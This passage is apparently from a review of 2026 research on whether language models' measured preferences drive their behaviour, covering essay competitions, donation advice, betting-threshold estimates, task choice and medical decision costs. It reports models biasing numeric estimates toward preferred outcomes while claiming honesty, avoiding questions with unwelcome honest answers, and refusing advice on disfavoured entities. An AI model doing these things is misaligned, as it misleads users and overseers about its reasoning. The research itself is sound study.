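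The researchers then asked each model to write essays, abstracts for grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and to translate texts from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's text was the best. For each comparison, the model wrote two texts from prompts that differed only in the promised outcome. One outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking and the other from the bottom third. Three other language models judged the texts without seeing the promises.

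The researchers used the same tasks and judges to test other changes to the prompt:

| Change to the prompt | Compared with | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promises a preferred outcome | A less preferred outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Adds a plea for the best possible work | No plea | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| Calls the model "world-class" at the task | "Skilled" at the task | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
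| Promises a harmful outcome | No sponsor or outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The plea for effort reliably improved the work in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task, while the preferred outcome did not reliably improve it in any of them.

The judges compared 8,400 pairs of texts for the test of preferred outcomes but called more than half of them ties, which the win rate excludes. Even at the top of the interval, a preferred outcome would therefore have won only about 3 more of every 100 pairs than it lost. A small effect could exist, but it would be far weaker than the effect of asking for good work.

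### Why might the promise have had no effect?

The plea improved the models' work, so they weren't already doing their best. The researchers also compared texts written for preferred outcomes with texts from the ordinary prompt, which had lost to those written with the plea. The texts written for preferred outcomes won only 48.6 per cent of the time.

A larger gap in utility between prizes did not reliably produce a larger difference in quality. In the three topics about saving lives, the prizes may have been too similar, since even the worst outcome saves at least one person or animal and a model might think all of them worth some effort. But the result also held for the policies, which included some that the models consistently ranked very low, such as a national ban on abortion. Promising to save 1,000 people produced no better work than a competition with no stated outcome. Letting the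 models reason before they wrote essays made no difference either.

Zhou and Ackerman report no check on whether the models believed that a sponsor would pay. A model that thought the promise was fictional would have no reason to try harder, however much it valued the outcome. Or it might have assumed that the sponsor would fund the same thing whoever won. In either case, its causal model would contain no path from the quality of its essay to the outcome, and we could learn nothing about its utilities from the null result.

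The results for harmful outcomes are some evidence that the models took the promise seriously. Essays written for these outcomes were about 15 words shorter than those written for no stated outcome, and the judges preferred them less often. But the comparison prompt had no sponsor, and a model can react to unpleasant words without trying to prevent what they describe. We could separate these explanations by announcing that the sponsor will fund the harmful outcome if the model *loses*. A model that is trying to prevent the harm should then write better than usual, while one that reacts only to the words should still write worse.

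The models may also not have known how to win. The plea made essays about 17 words longer and their vocabulary rarer, and the judges tended to like both changes. A model could follow an instruction to try harder without being able to work out for itself what would impress the judges.

Zhou and Ackerman conclude that the measured preferences don't motivate models the way similar preferences would motivate an animal, and that seemingly misaligned preferences are therefore not necessarily a safety concern. The experiment supports the claim about motivation, at least for these models and tasks. It is weaker evidence that the preferences are harmless, because a preference can affect what a model does without making it work harder.

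### Advice, refusals and accuracy

Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, tested five models from two companies on 72 entities that might receive donations. They first measured which entities each model preferred. In separate conversations, a simulated user asked which of two entities to give money to. The models' advice followed their preferences almost perfectly, with rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.98, although nobody had told them to use those preferences. The models also refused more often to give advice when they ranked the entities low.

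These correlations are less impressive than they look, because "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I give to?" are similar questions. By acknowledging that the decision was subjective, the user may also have invited the models to answer from their own preferences. Still, the models would not have given neutral advice to a user who wanted it.

The researchers then tested behaviour less closely related to the original question. A user asked for help with yes-or-no questions about short passages, saying that correct answers would win money for a named entity. Two models were more accurate for entities they preferred, one tended to be less accurate, and two showed no relationship. Even in the model with the strongest positive relationship, accuracy ranged only from 88.9 to 89.5 per cent.

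On harder tasks, which required web searches or attacks on practice computer systems, preferences made no detectable difference. Slama and colleagues warn that they ran too few trials to find a small effect. They suggest that training models to be helpful may outweigh any preference about who benefits. Or the preferences may be learned associations, which are enough to produce a consistent ranking but not to direct a model's work.

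### When the answer itself decides the outcome

Preferences have more influence when the prompt shows exactly how the model's answer will affect the outcome. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models for estimates, such as the total number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet in which the user and a friend would donate to a good cause if the estimate was above a threshold, and to a bad one otherwise. In other trials the causes were swapped. The threshold was the model's median estimate without the bet, so if a model ignored the bet, the donation would go to the good cause about half the time.

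Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave estimates in that range about 90 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.6 did so about 58 per cent of the time. The Claude models often adjusted their estimate until it crossed the threshold, while repeatedly stating in their reasoning that the estimate was honest.

The tasks differ in how much control they give the model, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the null result from the writing competition. A model can secure the good donation just by picking a number on the right side of the threshold, whereas winning the competition requires its essay to beat unknown rivals in front of unknown judges. The contrast between a good cause and a bad cause is also starker than in most of the competition's pairs.

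A preference for producing a good donation may not fully explain the bias. The bias was about as strong when the only consequence was that the user and the friend would have to run 200 metres naked. When the estimate decided only whether the user or the friend would pick the charity, Claude models still favoured the user, though less strongly.

In another experiment, Betley and colleagues told each model to send bitcoin to a named recipient, using a tool that always returned an error, and counted its attempts. Models made more attempts for recipients they had said they would like to see receive money. The correlation was 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

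The writing competition found no such link, perhaps because persistence may be easier to increase than quality. The figures are imprecise because there were only about 15 recipients, and they don't show that liking causes persistence. A model might make fewer attempts because it suspects that a payment is unsafe, and give the recipient a low rating for the same reason.

### Choosing a task and having to do it

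Most preference tests are about outcomes that will never happen. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) let 20 models choose between two tasks and then had them do the one they chose.

In one experiment, models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, such as converting 40 or 80 temperatures to Celsius. Some tasks were tedious, like alphabetizing words, and others were creative, like writing metaphors. The researchers controlled for output length and found that models generally chose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious, especially the more capable models. A preference for writing less can't explain this difference.

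In another experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer. They preferred explaining concepts to recommending products or making ethical judgments. They also avoided questions whose honest answer the user would probably not want to hear. An unwelcome answer lowered a question's rating by an average of 310 points across models, on the Elo scale used for chess. If two questions were otherwise alike, a model would therefore choose the one with the unwelcome answer only about 14 per cent of the time.

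Wang and colleagues call this covert sycophancy because the model avoids giving bad news but doesn't flatter the user. The experiment doesn't establish why the model does this. Language models decided which questions had unwelcome answers, and they disagreed moderately about such labels, so the model may be avoiding something that often accompanies bad news rather than the bad news itself.

More capable models had fewer preference cycles among the questions, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and the rate of cycles. Some of this correlation came from weaker models that tended to pick whichever option was in a certain position. When the researchers excluded the models with the most position bias, the correlation was −0.60, and a rank correlation was no longer statistically significant. They found no reliable trend for a set of professional tasks after the same exclusion.

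Anthropic has run similar tests on its own models. According to Wang and colleagues, its 2026 system cards for Claude Mythos and Claude Opus 4.6 (the reports that accompany a model's release) include revealed preferences between tasks, as did the Claude 4 card in 2025. The tests cover how helpful, harmful, difficult and urgent a task is, and how much agency it gives the model. They include only Claude models, so they can't show which preferences other companies' models share.

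Having to do the task it chooses may not give a model a stake in the choice. Wang and colleagues compare their design with experiments in which people receive what they choose and so have a reason to choose truthfully, but people have that reason only because they care what they receive. Someone who picks 80 conversions over 40 loses part of her afternoon, whereas we don't know that a model loses anything. In a causal influence diagram, making the model do the task adds an arrow from its choice to the task, but we still don't know whether there is an arrow from the task to a utility.

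One way to find out is to tell the model that it must do whichever version it *doesn't* name. If it wants to avoid tedious work, it should now name the longer list of temperatures. If it merely tends to name shorter lists when a task is tedious, it will keep naming the shorter one.

### What models report about their priorities

The priorities a model states can also differ from those that best explain its decisions. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, studied this with medical decisions about heart disease, diabetes, fever and crying infants. They asked each model how likely a patient was to have a condition, and separately asked it to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer the decision.

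If p is the model's probability that the patient is ill, the expected costs are

diagnose: (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm

rule out: p × cost of a missed illness

defer: cost of deferring.

The researchers used the noisy choice rule to find the costs that best explained each model's decisions, and also asked the model what costs it would use. The models generally reported a larger gap between the cost of a missed illness and that of a false alarm than their decisions implied. To use invented numbers, suppose a model reports that a missed illness is ten times as bad, but its decisions imply only three times. If it couldn't defer, the reported costs would require it to diagnose any patient with more than a 9 per cent chance of being ill, while the costs implied by its decisions would put the threshold at 25 per cent.

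| Model | Decisions that match its reported costs | Decisions that match the fitted costs | The same, when the prompt includes its own probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% |

The fitted costs have an advantage over the reported ones because they are scored on the same decisions used to estimate them. Some models also deferred almost every time, which any sufficiently low cost of deferring explains. Still, the reported costs predict the decisions poorly. Asking for costs in a specific case instead of in general made little difference for GPT-5 with high reasoning and made DeepSeek R1's reports worse.

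The gap that Abels and colleagues found between one-off choices and games was most consistent for the model's own earnings. For the partner's earnings and the environment, the gap varied by game and model.

Yamin and colleagues also tried to change the models' priorities by stating the costs in the prompt. The fitted costs usually moved towards the stated ones, though often too little or too far, and sometimes they moved away. The improvement in performance predicted from these changes in the fitted costs had a correlation of 0.91 with the actual improvement.

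Giving the models accurate probabilities made them act as if deferring were more costly. If beliefs and utilities are separate parts of a model's decision-making, correcting its beliefs should leave its costs unchanged. Improvements predicted on that assumption had a slightly negative correlation with the actual ones (−0.26). When the researchers estimated new costs from the decisions made with the accurate probabilities, the correlation rose to 0.75. For these models, the fitted utility therefore describes behaviour under one kind of prompt, and we can't assume it will stay the same when we supply better information.

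### Changing the value inside the model

A utility function fitted to a model's choices may only summarize them, or it may correspond to something inside the model that causes them. To find out, we would have to change the internal activity that represents an outcome's value and see whether the model's choices change.

The probes of Mazeika and colleagues suggest where to look, but a probe can find information that the model doesn't use.

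Prompts can't settle this either, because stating the consequences of a medical error may change a model's priorities or just give it an instruction to follow. Slama and colleagues suggest testing for causation with steering vectors, which are patterns that researchers add to a model's internal activity while it runs. Neither their study nor the other behavioural studies above included such a test.

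Suppose a model prefers saving pandas to saving tarantulas. We could find the pattern of activity that distinguishes outcomes it ranks high from those it ranks low, and add that pattern only while the model reads about the tarantulas. If this made the model choose the tarantulas, and adding a random pattern of the same strength did not, we would have evidence that the represented value causes its choices. We would also have to swap the order of the options, in case the pattern made the model more likely to answer "B" whichever option that was.

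With the same pattern in place, we could ask the model for advice about donations to protect each species, and offer to save tarantulas if it wrote a good essay. If its choices and advice changed but its essays didn't, the representation would affect how the model judges outcomes, but not how hard it works to bring them about.
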